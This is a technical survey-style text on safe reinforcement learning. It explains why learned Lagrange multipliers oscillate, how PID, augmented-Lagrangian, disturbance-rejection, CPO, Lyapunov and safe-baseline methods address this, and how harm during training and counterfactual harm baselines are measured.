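One could deploy the average by saving the policy from every round and drawing one at random for each episode. This reproduces the optimal mixture in Craft World, but it requires storing many networks, and Moskovitz and colleagues warn that averaging the networks' parameters is no substitute.

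They illustrate the problem with the function xy, where one player picks x to make the product small and the other picks y to make it large. The solution is x = y = 0. If both take gradient steps of size η at the same time, x becomes x − ηy and y becomes y + ηx, so

(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

The distance from the solution grows at every step, whatever the step size. If the players instead take turns, with the second responding to the first's new position, they stay within a bounded region but keep circling the solution.

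Moskovitz and colleagues reduce the oscillation with the optimistic gradient, which replaces the current gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one. This treats the latest change in the gradient as a forecast of the next change, and bends the path inwards towards the solution. They prove last-iterate convergence when both the policy and the multiplier use optimistic updates, and show that using them for only one is not enough in general. This is inconvenient for engineers who would rather change only the rule for λ and leave a well-tuned learning algorithm alone. The proof also relies on the convexity of occupation measures, which does not carry over to a neural network's parameters, so the evidence for networks is experimental.

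### A spring without friction

The swings in the trace may seem to come from the agent's abrupt switches between two behaviours. They also occur when the agent changes gradually. Let p be the probability that the agent keeps the key and otherwise returns it. Task reward is −25 + p and harm is 8 + 90p, so the Lagrangian for a budget of 20 is

L = −25 + p − λ(90p − 12).

If p climbs the slope of L while λ responds to the excess harm at a rate α, then

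dp/dt = 1 − 90λ and dλ/dt = α(90p − 12).

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

d²p/dt² = −90 · dλ/dt = −8100α(p − 12/90).

A weight on a frictionless spring obeys the same equation. The probability p swings around its correct value of 12/90 and never comes to rest, unless it reaches 0 or 1. A larger α corresponds to a stiffer spring and makes the swings faster. The multiplier λ peaks a quarter of a cycle after harm does, because λ keeps rising for as long as harm is over budget. λ is therefore highest when harm returns to 20, and it pushes harm well below the limit before coming down again. Stooke and colleagues observed the same lag when training a simulated four-legged robot.

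They take the general version of this equation from Platt and Barr's *Constrained Differential Optimization* (1988). Let x stand for the policy's parameters, f(x) for the negative of the task reward, and g(x) for the excess harm, J_C − d. To keep the derivation simple, suppose that harm must equal the budget exactly. The policy and the multiplier follow

dx/dt = −∇f − λ∇g and dλ/dt = αg.

Differentiating the first equation with respect to time gives

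d²x/dt² = −(∇²f + λ∇²g) dx/dt − (dλ/dt)∇g,

and substituting the second and collecting terms gives

d²x/dt² + A dx/dt + αg∇g = 0, with A = ∇²f + λ∇²g.

The last term on the left is the spring, which pulls the policy towards the budget with a force that grows with the excess, and the middle term is the friction. Platt and Barr proved that if A is positive definite, meaning that the Lagrangian curves the right way in every direction, the system settles on a policy that satisfies the constraint, though often after oscillating around that policy.

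In Craft World A, the damping is zero because reward and harm are both linear in p. Harm budgets that call for a mixture of behaviours are therefore especially prone to oscillation. The tie between mixtures prevents a fixed weight from picking out the right one, and it also removes the damping that would make a learned weight settle.

### Proportional, integral and derivative control

Step 4 of the loop adds up past excesses. Control engineers know this rule as integral control, and they know it is slow to react and tends to overshoot. Their usual fix is a PID controller, which adds a proportional and a derivative term. Stooke and colleagues applied it to the multiplier:

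λ = max(0, K_P · Δ + K_I · I + K_D · ∂).

Here Δ is the current excess harm, J_C − d; I is the running total of the excesses, never allowed below zero; and ∂ is the increase in harm since the previous round, or zero if harm has fallen. The engineer chooses the three gains. With K_P = K_D = 0, the formula reduces to the ordinary update.

The proportional term raises λ as soon as harm goes over budget and lowers it as soon as harm comes back, without waiting for the total to build up or run down. It supplies the missing friction. In the Craft World equation, adding β times the current excess to λ gives

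d²p/dt² + 8100β dp/dt + 8100α(p − 12/90) = 0.

The swings now die away, and p no longer oscillates around 12/90 when β ≥ √α/45. In the general equation, the friction matrix A gains the term β∇g∇gᵀ, which can only add friction. The derivative term reacts to rising harm while harm is still within the budget. The integral term is still needed because the excess is zero at the solution, so only the accumulated total can hold λ at the right value.

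All of this depends on the policy changing gradually. If the Craft World agent still jumped to its exact best response each round, harm would be either 98 or 8 under any rule for λ.

Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation or slow recovery from overshoot in most Safety Gym tasks when they used only the integral term. In a task where the robot dog has to press buttons without touching hazards, K_I = 0.01 produced large swings in harm at cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200, and adding K_P = 1 damped them at every limit. A larger integral gain can also suppress the swings, but at K_I = 0.1, λ jumped from one extreme to the other over the first 500 updates and the final return was lower. With K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term, λ held fairly steady and the return stayed high. In all four tasks where they summed the excess harm over each training run, the proportional term reduced the total for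 integral gains below 0.1. In further runs, the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot and slowed the rise of harm towards the limit.

Someone still has to choose the gains, and suitable values depend on the units of reward. If every reward in Craft World were ten times larger, the agent would switch behaviour at λ = 1/9 instead of 1/90. With η still at 0.0002, it would keep the key for eight rounds instead of one before first returning it. To solve this, Stooke and colleagues rescale the harm part of each policy update by the relative sizes of the reward and harm gradients. In a simple navigation task, the learning curves were then almost the same whether they multiplied rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

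In *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024) studied why other popular update rules fail. Momentum, which speeds up ordinary training by carrying over part of each earlier step, tends to make the swings worse because λ keeps rising after harm has returned to the budget. They also tested a variant of the proportional term that smooths noisy measurements with a moving average. On a small classification problem with constraints, it was the only method they tried that converged to the correct multipliers, although they tuned every method by grid search.

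They also argue against dual restarts, an earlier remedy for overshoot that resets λ to zero once the constraint holds with room to spare. In Craft World, restarts would make the agent alternate forever between returning the key and keeping it. When the agent returns the key, harm falls to 8 and λ resets to zero, so in the next round it keeps the key. Harm would average 53, against a budget of 20.

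Proportional-integral control is closely related to the optimistic gradient. If both gains equal η and there is no smoothing, λ changes in each round by η times the difference between twice the current excess and the previous excess, which is the optimistic update. Moskovitz and colleagues warn that one optimistic player is not enough, and in their example of xy, controlling one player with equal gains cancels the outward drift but leaves a cycle. Controlling one player can still converge in that example, because a proportional gain larger than the integral gain makes the path spiral inwards if the steps are small. Stooke and colleagues used a proportional gain 100 times the integral gain when they damped the robot dog's swings.

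### A penalty on squared excess

The augmented Lagrangian is an older way to supply friction. It subtracts a further penalty that grows with the square of the excess:

J_R − λ(J_C − d) − (κ/2)(J_C − d)².

For a limit that harm may stay below, the penalty switches off once harm is far enough under budget. In Craft World, the squared term breaks the tie between mixtures. The best response to λ is now

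p = 12/90 + (1 − 90λ)/(8100κ),

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. Take κ = 0.001. At λ = 0 the agent keeps the key in about 26% of runs, and harm is about 31, an excess of 11.1. Using κ as the step size, the multiplier becomes 0.001 × 11.1, or 1/90, and in the second round the agent keeps the key in exactly two runs out of 15. The method settles immediately in an example where the ordinary update cycles for ever.

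Real problems are harder, because no fixed reward per step can express a penalty on the square of an average. What an algorithm can do is follow the slope of the augmented Lagrangian,

∇J_R − (λ + κ(J_C − d))∇J_C.

This is the slope of the ordinary Lagrangian with λ + κ(J_C − d) as the weight on harm. Since λ is the accumulated excess and κ(J_C − d) is proportional to the current excess, the method is proportional-integral control with κ as the proportional gain. The squared penalty adds a term κg∇²g to the friction matrix, and this term may have the wrong sign. Stooke and colleagues describe their controller as providing the same benefit as the squared penalty without this drawback, but the multiplier inside A already includes the proportional part under their controller, so the same term is there too. When κ = β, the two methods follow the same path in continuous time.

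Two recent algorithms build on this idea. In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) add the extra weight only while harm is over budget, and divide it by the square of how steeply harm changes with the policy's parameters. When harm changes steeply, a small policy change brings it back to the limit and a large one overshoots, but the policy has to move further when harm is nearly flat. They show that the correction is zero for any policy within the budget, so it does not change the solutions of the original problem.

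In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Zhang, Yang and colleagues study a harder case, in which every state has its own limit. A second neural network must supply a multiplier for each state. Raising the penalty near a hazard can also raise it in safe states nearby, and later training can erase penalties that the agent still needs, so the oscillations get worse. Their method combines a squared penalty with a calculated target for each multiplier, and trains the network to match the targets. They say PID control adds settings to tune, lacks guarantees and often does no better than the ordinary update.

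### Estimating the disturbance

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, use a more elaborate controller from engineering, active disturbance rejection control. They model harm as the position x of a moving object whose acceleration is f − λ, where λ is the multiplier. (They print a plus sign before λ, but their update rule follows only if the sign is a minus.) The disturbance f covers everything else that changes harm, including the policy's own learning and random noise. An observer, a short calculation that runs alongside training, estimates f from how harm has been changing and how large λ has been. The controller then adds this estimate to λ to cancel the disturbance.

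It also replaces the fixed budget with a target that starts at the current level of harm and falls smoothly to d. If harm starts at 98 and is not yet changing, and the budget is 20, the target at time t is

r(t) = 20 + 78(1 + c_r t)e^(−c_r t),

where c_r sets the speed. With c_r = 0.1, the target is about 77 at t = 10 and 23 at t = 50. The agent therefore has a looser budget early in training, which prevents the sudden jump in λ that leads to overshoot. After substitution, the rule for λ has the same proportional, integral and derivative terms as a PID controller, but it applies them to the distance from the moving target and ties their gains together through the speed of the observer.

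Zhang and colleagues combined each rule for λ with four reinforcement learning algorithms and measured how often harm exceeded the budget during training. The two tasks were a simulated car pushing a box and a racing car driving to a goal.

| Task | Learning algorithm | Ordinary update | PID | Disturbance rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarPush | PPO | 68% | 62% | 42% |
| CarPush | TRPO | 55% | 45% | 29% |
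| CarPush | DDPG | 66% | 52% | 47% |
| CarPush | TD3 | 81% | 70% | 41% |
| RacecarGoal | PPO | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| RacecarGoal | TRPO | 64% | 49% | 34% |
| RacecarGoal | DDPG | 71% | 72% | 68% |
| RacecarGoal | TD3 | 75% | 73% | 71% |

The new controller did best in all eight comparisons, although its lead with DDPG and TD3 in the racing task is small compared with the variation between runs. Even in its best result, harm was over budget for 29% of training. The controller's moving target and adjustable observer both seem to matter. In the racing task with PPO, the share of training in which harm was over budget rose from 33% to 65% when Zhang and colleagues removed the moving target, and to 54% when they removed the adjustable observer.

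According to the abstract, the controller reduces the rate of violations by up to 74%, their size by up to 89% and average cost by up to 67%. These figures match one comparison with PID in the racing task, using the best of three values tried for one controller gain. Harm exceeded the budget 20% of the time with that gain at 0.01, 33% at 0.1 and 70% at 1, compared with 79% for PID. The controller beat PID at all three settings, but it still needs tuning.

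### Leaving the multiplier on after training

The methods so far aim to make the loop settle, so that the final policy can be used with λ fixed. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, whose three-place problem could not be solved with any fixed pair of weights, proposed letting λ keep changing. In their method, state augmentation, the agent also observes the current value of λ. It learns during training what to do for each value, and after deployment λ continues to rise and fall with measured harm.

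When λ updates after each episode of deployment in Craft World, the trace above repeats. The agent keeps the key in two episodes out of every 15, and average harm is 20. The oscillation that made the final policy unreliable now produces the right mixture. It does so without randomizing, so anyone with the record of past harm could work out why the agent kept the key on a given day. In the three-place problem, a side the agent has neglected gains weight until the agent goes there, so the visits even out over time.

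The method requires measuring harm both during training and after deployment. Harm is easy to measure in a simulator, but a delivery robot may never detect which people it has inconvenienced.

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, adjust λ after deployment without having trained the agent on different values of it. Their agent is a Transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. Its parameters are frozen, and it adapts to an unfamiliar task by reading the record of its own earlier episodes. An added output predicts the immediate cost ĉ of each action, and the agent then chooses actions with probabilities

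π_λ(a) ∝ π(a) · exp(−λĉ(a)).

After each episode, λ rises or falls in proportion to the difference between the actual cost and the budget. λ starts at zero, so the first episode receives no correction.

Kwon and colleagues compared the method with a similar agent that receives the remaining budget as an input but has no multiplier. The method had a lower average cost in all five test environments, but a lower final return in four. The biggest drop in return was from 351 to 286, with a four-legged robot called Ant.

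The Ant results also show that raising λ does not always reduce harm. Compared with the same model with λ held at zero, the multiplier cut the share of episodes over budget from 21.0% to 18.4%, but average excess per episode rose from 1.56 to 2.23. Kwon and colleagues prove that a higher λ never raises the predicted cost of the next action as long as the agent reads the same record. But different actions lead to a different record, and the prediction covers only one step, so an action with a low predicted cost can lead to high-cost actions later.

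### What a cap on the multiplier does

Many implementations cap λ at some maximum, λ_max. This stops λ from growing without end when no policy can meet the budget, and it shortens the recovery from a bad start. Suppose the Craft World agent needs 1,000 rounds to discover that it can return the key at all, and keeps it until then. With η = 0.0002, λ climbs to 15.6. The agent would then wait for the other agent for about 3,650 rounds, and return the key for another 412, before λ fell back to 1/90. With λ_max = 0.05, λ would be back in 17 rounds.

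A cap changes the problem being solved, however. The worst that the opponent who chooses λ can now do to a policy that exceeds the budget is to choose λ_max, so the agent in effect maximises

J_R − λ_max · max(0, J_C − d).

The agent receives no penalty for harm within the budget and a fixed penalty for each unit above it, equal to the cap the designer chose. It respects the budget only if the cap is at least as high as the shadow price λ\*. In Craft World with a cap of 0.01, the agent keeps the key whatever the budget. With a cap of 0.5 it can meet a budget of 20, but if the budget is 0 it returns the key and causes 8 units of harm, because waiting would require a weight of 1. To choose a safe cap, the designer has to know roughly what λ\* is, but training was supposed to find that.

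Tessler and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix. They allow the cap, λ_max, to be infinite when their assumption about getting stuck holds. When it fails, they say the constraint is only a regularising term and λ_max "defines the maximal regularization allowed". A very high cap also weakens other guarantees. For example, in Belouadah and colleagues' analysis, the bound on the number of steps needed to get close to a solution grows faster than the square of λ_max.

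To set the cap on the multiplier, Kwon and colleagues try eight fixed multipliers between 0.3 and 1,000 on the training tasks and take the largest one up to which the agent keeps more than 75% of the return it earns without a penalty. This gives caps of 1, 10 or 30, depending on the environment. On the training tasks, the average multiplier peaked at less than half its cap, so the cap may seldom have limited it. When the cap does limit the multiplier, the 75% rule restricts how much task performance the agent will sacrifice to stay within the harm budget.

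## Harm done while the agent is still learning

A learned multiplier can keep harm within budget on average even though many policies along the way exceed it. In the Craft World trace with a budget of 20, the agent keeps the key in two rounds out of every 15 and causes 98 units of harm each time. The harm is real if the other agent is a person rather than a few lines of code, and a better policy later does not undo it.

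### Final, total and worst harm

When all training takes place in a simulator, only the final policy can hurt anyone. A simulated robot can crash ten thousand times during training, and the only thing lost is computing time.

When training involves people, the total harm over training matters as well as the final policy's harm, because people suffer the harm done along the way. The worst intermediate policy matters if a single bad round could do irreparable damage, or if an engineer might stop training at any time and deploy the current policy. An agent that keeps learning after release has no final policy, so evaluators can consider only its total harm and its worst policy.

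Ray and colleagues expect more training to move into the real world, because interactions between people and AI systems are hard to simulate. OpenAI gives the example of a factory robot arm that flails at random when training starts and could hit a worker. A fence can keep workers away from the arm, but it can't separate people from a robot whose job is to move among them.

Ray and colleagues recommend measuring total harm by the cost rate, which is the sum of all harm in training divided by the number of steps. A Safety Gym episode lasts 1,000 steps and their budget is 25 per episode, so the average training episode is within budget if the cost rate is at most 0.025. They prefer this to counting only harm above the budget, because equal amounts of harm usually mean equal risk. They concede that a run with large swings in harm can have the same cost rate as a steady one, and that a very long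 run can have a low cost rate despite a bad start.

### When cautious rounds cancel harmful ones

Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, distinguish two ways of adding up violations over K rounds of training. If π_k is the policy in round k, the signed sum is

Σ (J_C(π_k) − d),

and the sum of excesses only is

Σ max(0, J_C(π_k) − d).

A round under budget cancels a round over budget in the signed sum, but counts as zero in the other sum.

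Suppose the Craft World agent trains for four rounds with a harm budget of 20 units. Always returning the key causes 8 units of harm. Expected harm rises to 26 if the agent keeps the key a fifth of the time, to 38 if it keeps it a third of the time, and to 56 if it keeps it eight times out of 15. Here are three possible training runs.

| Expected harm in rounds 1 to 4 | Total harm | Signed sum | Excesses only | Worst round |
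|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, 20 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 38, 8, 26, 8 | 80 | 0 | 24 | 38 |
| 56, 8, 8, 8 | 80 | 0 | 36 | 56 |

In the middle run, the differences from the budget are +18, −12, +6 and −12. These sum to zero even though the agent was over budget half the time. The final policy doesn't help detect this, because the two uneven runs end with a less harmful policy than the steady one.

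Which measure to use depends on what the budget means. If it is only a target for the overall amount of harm, the three runs are equally bad, because each causes 80 units. If it is the most harm anyone should have to risk in a single round, only the steady run is acceptable. The primal-dual loop from the trace does badly by the second standard. Its signed sum returns to zero every 15 rounds, but its total excess grows by 156 each time, for as long as training continues.

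None of these measures shows how long a violation lasts within an episode. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, compare two paths past a forbidden zone with similar total costs. One agent spends up to eight steps in a row inside the zone, while the other never spends more than three. For each episode, they divide the longest unbroken run of costly steps by the episode's length. They then take the largest value in each batch of episodes and average these values over a period of training. They argue that brief crossings are less harmful, and more useful because they teach the agent where the boundary is.

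### Assuming the best about untried actions

Efroni and colleagues analysed four algorithms for learning an unfamiliar environment with finitely many states. All four are optimistic, meaning they assume the best about both reward and harm where the agent has little data. In Craft World, such an agent would assume that leaving with the key harms nobody until experience showed otherwise.

Two of the algorithms solve a linear program before every episode, and their sum of excesses grows no faster than √K, ignoring constants and logarithms. The average excess per episode therefore shrinks towards zero, and quadrupling the number of episodes halves the bound on it. The other two algorithms use a multiplier, and Efroni and colleagues could bound only their signed sum. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) attributes this to the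 multiplier's oscillation, which prevents the individual policies from approximately meeting the limit.

Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, proved the stronger kind of guarantee for an efficient primal-dual method. They give the agent a small bonus for acting unpredictably and shrink the multiplier by a small fraction in every round. Both changes damp the swings, but they also shift the solution slightly, because the shrinking multiplier stays above zero only if harm keeps exceeding the budget. The changes therefore have to be weaker in longer training runs.

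The damped method's guarantee, however, improves much more slowly as the number of episodes, K, grows. The sum of excesses grows no faster than K^0.93, so halving the bound on the average takes roughly 20,000 times as many episodes. Müller and colleagues think a better analysis could tighten this bound, and the method did better than the bound in their simulations, which used small random problems where reward and safety conflicted. The ordinary primal-dual method kept breaking the limit for as long as they ran it, while the damped version's swings died away. Raising the ordinary method's step size made its swings faster but did not change their size. The ordinary method still looked better on the signed sum, which lets episodes under the limit offset those over it.

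### Small steps in Constrained Policy Optimization

With a budget meant to hold throughout training, another approach is to check each policy update before making it. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, introduced the first general method of this kind for neural networks, known as CPO. At each update, CPO looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward, subject to two conditions:

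- current harm plus the estimated change in harm is at most d, and
- the new policy's action probabilities differ from the old ones by at most δ on average (measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions).

The second condition defines a trust region, the set of policies close enough to the current one for the estimates to be reliable. The estimates come from states the current policy visited, and a very different policy would visit other states. CPO also recalculates the multiplier from scratch at every update, so it can't build up a large multiplier that takes thousands of rounds to come down.

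Achiam and colleagues proved that the harm after an update is at most

d + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C/(1 − γ)².

ε_C is the largest change in expected future harm that results, in any state, from letting the new policy choose one action there and the old policy choose all later ones.

The bound is weak at ordinary settings. In their own tests of CPO, Eckel and colleagues used δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, which makes the last term about 1,400 times ε_C. If the agent can cause at most one unit of harm per step, discounted harm cannot exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative unless ε_C is below about 0.07. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) extends the same analysis. Its bound also loosens as γ approaches 1, and neither bound accounts for error from estimating harm on a limited number of episodes.

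CPO also needs a starting policy that is already within budget. If a bad update leaves no permitted step, the algorithm ignores reward and only reduces harm until it is back within the limit. As a further margin, Achiam and colleagues added the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps to the harm signal.

The experiments in "Constrained Policy Optimization" used simulated robots that had to run in circles without leaving a safe area or collect apples while avoiding bombs. The paper's method, CPO, held harm close to the limit in every task. A primal-dual method, which adjusts a multiplier on harm during training, usually met the limit by the end but not throughout. In one task, a four-legged robot trained with the primal-dual method stayed roughly within the limit until it learned to run, at about the 350th update. Harm then rose faster than the method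 could raise the multiplier. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations in the simplest tasks but could reduce reward substantially.

### The 2019 Safety Gym comparison

Two years later, Ray and colleagues got the opposite result. They tested CPO against two primal-dual (Lagrangian) methods in 18 Safety Gym environments, with three training runs for each. A simple point robot, a car and a four-legged robot had to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes without touching hazards. PPO and TRPO are standard learning algorithms with no limit on harm. The scores below are relative to PPO, and excess harm is how far the trained policy's harm exceeds the budget.

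| Method | Return | Excess harm after training | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO, no limit | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO with a learned multiplier | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO with a learned multiplier | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

CPO earned more reward, but mainly by breaking the limit. Its final policies caused well over half as much excess harm as an agent with no limit, and its cost rate was more than double that of the Lagrangian methods. Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors, and suggest that these environments were harder than the earlier ones. They also left out the predicted-risk margin and tuned every method by hand, so the test does not show the best CPO could do. In the 2017 experiments, though, CPO had come close to the limit even without the margin.

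The Lagrangian methods' low harm is less impressive for the four-legged robot, because a robot that achieves almost nothing can easily avoid harm. With a learned multiplier, PPO achieved a normalised return of 0.0 and TRPO achieved 0.054, although the same robot learned to walk when it had no limit on harm.

The comparison changed the direction of research. Joshua Achiam, who co-wrote both papers, later worked with Stooke and Abbeel on PID control of the multiplier. The comparison is now a historical result and does not rank later methods.

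### A limit in every state

CPO applies its limit to the policy as a whole. Lyapunov methods, which borrow an idea from the study of stable physical systems, break the budget into a condition for each state. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) adapted these methods to robots with continuous actions.

A Lyapunov function L gives each state x an allowance for future harm. The allowance in the starting state is at most d, and in every state the policy must satisfy

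E[c(x) + γL(x′)] ≤ L(x),

where x′ is the next state. Harm now plus the expected allowance afterwards may not exceed the allowance now. Applying this inequality at one step after another shows that total expected harm from the start can't exceed the first allowance, and therefore can't exceed d.

To construct L, the designer needs a baseline policy that already meets the budget. The allowance in each state is the harm the baseline would cause from that state onward, plus a share of the budget it leaves unused. If the Craft World baseline always returns the key, it causes 8 units of harm and leaves 12 unused. The learning agent can use those 12 by keeping the key in two runs out of 15. Each new policy then serves as the baseline for the next update.

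Chow and colleagues enforce the condition in two ways. One adjusts the network's parameters after each update, and the other adds a final layer that corrects each action. In simulated tasks and in navigation with a real robot, they report that their methods balanced performance and safety during training better than CPO or the Lagrangian method did. But the guarantee holds only if the estimates of future harm are accurate. A neural network's estimates are not, so they also include an emergency update that reduces harm when the agent exceeds the limit.

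### Starting from a policy known to be safe

A safe baseline can also take over in the middle of an episode. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, a method based on this idea. The agent starts with a cautious policy, which it may have learned in a simulator or from recorded data, and tries to improve on it without exceeding the budget in any episode.

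SOOPER trains several neural networks to predict what the environment will do next, and treats disagreement between them as a sign of ignorance. Before each action a, the agent checks whether

harm so far + γ^t · Q(s, a) < d.

Here t is the number of steps taken, and Q is a pessimistic estimate of the harm that will follow if the agent takes action a and then hands over to the cautious policy. Q includes a penalty wherever the networks disagree. If the total reaches d, the cautious policy acts instead.

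The agent does its riskier experiments inside the learned model. A simulated episode ends whenever the cautious policy would have taken over, and the agent then receives a low estimate of what that policy would have earned, so it has an incentive to find better behaviour that doesn't trigger the takeover. It also gets a bonus for visiting places where the networks disagree, because data from those places will make the harm estimates less pessimistic.

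Wendl and colleagues proved that, with high probability, expected harm stays within budget in every episode while the policy's reward approaches the best possible. The proof assumes that similar states and actions have similar consequences, and that the designer knows in advance how similar. It also assumes that the model's uncertainty estimates are reliable, and that the cautious policy is safe even in states it would never have entered by itself.

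They ran four kinds of experiment.

| Task | Where the cautious policy came from | Harm during learning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five simulated robot and control tasks | Training with different physics | Within the limit in all five | At least level with every rival that kept to the limit |
| Safety Gym navigation | Two million recorded steps | Within the limit | Higher than all rivals |
| Balancing a pole, from camera images | Training with different physics | Within the limit | Near the best possible |
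| A real remote-controlled race car avoiding tyres | A simulator | Within the limit in results averaged over five training runs | About twice that of the cautious policy |

The methods compared with SOOPER included a primal-dual method that started from the same cautious policies. SOOPER's measured harm stayed within the limit on every task. In the 2026 tests of disturbance-rejection control, even the best result had harm over budget for 29% of training, though those tests used different tasks and started without a safe policy.

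In the simulations, Wendl and colleagues normally measured harm as an average over 128 runs, which can stay within budget even when single runs exceed it. They also counted harm only from the point where SOOPER took over, which leaves out any harm done while collecting the two million recorded steps. If a robot had collected those steps among people, that harm would belong in the total.

An older family of methods, conservative exploration, uses a safe baseline differently. As Efroni and colleagues describe it, the agent follows the baseline to build up a margin, then uses that margin to experiment. Applied to harm, this would allow rounds of 8, 8, 8 and 56 with a budget of 20, but not the same rounds in reverse, because cautious rounds can offset harmful ones only if they come first. Efroni and colleagues say that these methods have strong guarantees but perform poorly in practice because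 they are too cautious.

### Budgets that change during training

A designer can also change the budget as training goes on. The disturbance-rejection controller's falling target, for example, permits more harm early on. In the Craft World example, with the speed set to 0.1, the part of the target above 20 adds up to 78 × 2/0.1 = 1,560 units of excess harm, even if the agent follows the target perfectly. The ordinary loop produces 156 units of excess every 15 rounds, so it takes about 150 rounds to reach the same total. The falling target therefore reduces total excess harm only in training runs longer than that, and the people present at the beginning suffer most of the excess.

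The opposite schedule starts with a tight budget and loosens it as the agent learns. SOOPER has this effect without an explicit schedule, because its penalty for uncertainty uses up part of the budget at first and shrinks as data comes in. A tight start suits training among people, while a loose start makes more sense in a simulator, where early harm hurts no one.

A simpler precaution is to aim slightly below the real limit throughout. Müller and colleagues describe a small margin of this kind, which turns their result from near-compliance into strict compliance in most episodes. How many points the agent loses to a margin depends on the shadow price. In Craft World, it loses 0.07 points by aiming for 14 instead of 20, but six points by aiming for 2 instead of 8. A margin helps only against small swings. If the agent jumps between 8 and 98, as it does in the trace, aiming for 14 doesn't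 keep the bad rounds under 20.

### What an ignorant agent can't avoid

None of these remedies can guarantee that an agent with no knowledge of its surroundings will stay within budget while it explores. Müller and colleagues explain that, without further assumptions, the agent can't know that an action is unsafe until it has tried it at least once.

Craft World could have two versions. In the first, the other agent has its own key, so taking the shared one harms nobody. In the second, the other agent has no key and loses 90 more points if the learning agent leaves with the shared key than if the learning agent returns it. A learning agent that has never left with the key, and has no other information, can't tell the two versions apart, so it must behave the same way in both. If it ever leaves with the key, it does harm in the second version, but if it never does, it wastes a step every time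 in the first.

Pessimism doesn't remove this dilemma. Suppose the agent's cautious policy is to wait. Returning the key would do 8 units of harm, but the agent adds a penalty of 15 for its uncertainty, for a pessimistic estimate of 23. That exceeds its budget of 20, so it won't try. The penalty can fall only if the agent can learn about returning the key from experience with similar actions. Wendl and colleagues therefore have to assume that similar actions have similar effects, because otherwise the agent would wait forever.

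Ray and colleagues point out that standard methods that neither model the environment nor store past experience must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them. These repeated events add to the harm. An agent with a model can learn more from each accident, but it may still need at least one to learn from.

Even designing a cautious policy requires prior knowledge of what causes harm. In Craft World, the designer can tell that waiting is harmless by reading the other agent's routine and seeing that it loses nothing. A delivery robot that stands still on a pavement may be blocking a wheelchair, and it won't learn that this is harmful unless somebody has already recorded it as a harm.

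## What the budget counts and whom it protects

The budget d protects people only as well as the harm cost measures harm to them. Two designers who measure the other agent's losses from different baselines can both set a budget of 8 in Craft World and get agents that treat that other agent very differently.

### Worse off than what?

So far, harm in Craft World has meant any shortfall from −25, the other agent's return when the learning agent waits. This baseline treats waiting as the default behaviour, but a designer could choose another.

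| Default behaviour | Other agent's return under it | Harm from keeping the key | Harm from returning it | Harm from waiting | What a budget of 8 allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | −25 | 98 | 8 | 0 | Returning the key every time |
| Returning the key | −33 | 90 | 0 | 0 | Keeping it in 4 runs out of 45 |
| Keeping the key | −123 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Keeping it every time |

A designer who compared the agent with an earlier version trained only on task reward would end up with keeping the key as the default, even though that may seem perverse.

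All three rows use the definition of harm from *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022). Harm is the utility a person would have had under a default action minus the utility the person actually had, and a negative result counts as zero. This follows what philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account, which *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) words as a decision harming a person if and only if she would have been better off without it.

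The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state, which the loss-only caring reward uses. It needs no simulation, but *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced a test environment for side effects, points out that this baseline attributes all natural change to the agent. If a storm flattens the flowers while the robot is at work, the damage counts against the robot.

Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing solves that problem but creates others. The comparison requires a full simulation, and in a chaotic environment inaction can lead to many different outcomes. An agent penalized for every departure from the inaction outcome may also undo the good it has done. A harm cost that counts only losses removes this incentive but leaves a related loophole. If the agent stops a stranger from trampling Alice's flowers and later tramples them itself, the cost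 records no harm because Alice is no worse off than under inaction.

A stepwise baseline closes the loophole by comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on. But doing nothing can also cause harm, and *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) notes that the agent is not penalized for side effects that inaction would also have caused. For example, a car that does nothing on a bend leaves the road, so an agent driving it would not be penalized for the resulting damage. Following the road would be a better default, but such a default is hard to define for every task. Another option, which *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) credits to Kosoy, is to compare the agent with one that always hands its decisions to a human.

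Whoever chooses the default can use it to hide harm. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes charging AI agents for actions with side effects and setting the default in a contract beforehand, so that the operator can't see the charge first and then pick the default that makes it smallest.

### Harm the agent could not avert

A truck that starts close to a wall at high speed will hit it whatever the driver does. If a designer allows no collisions, no policy can meet the limit from that start, and the multiplier grows without bound. The designer could train only from safe starts, but the agent would then learn little about emergencies.

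Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024), in *Do No Harm*, charge the agent only for what it adds to the damage. They assume a default policy μ, such as braking hard, and define the harm at state s_t as

H(s_t) = E[max(0, G_π − max(0, E[G_μ]))].

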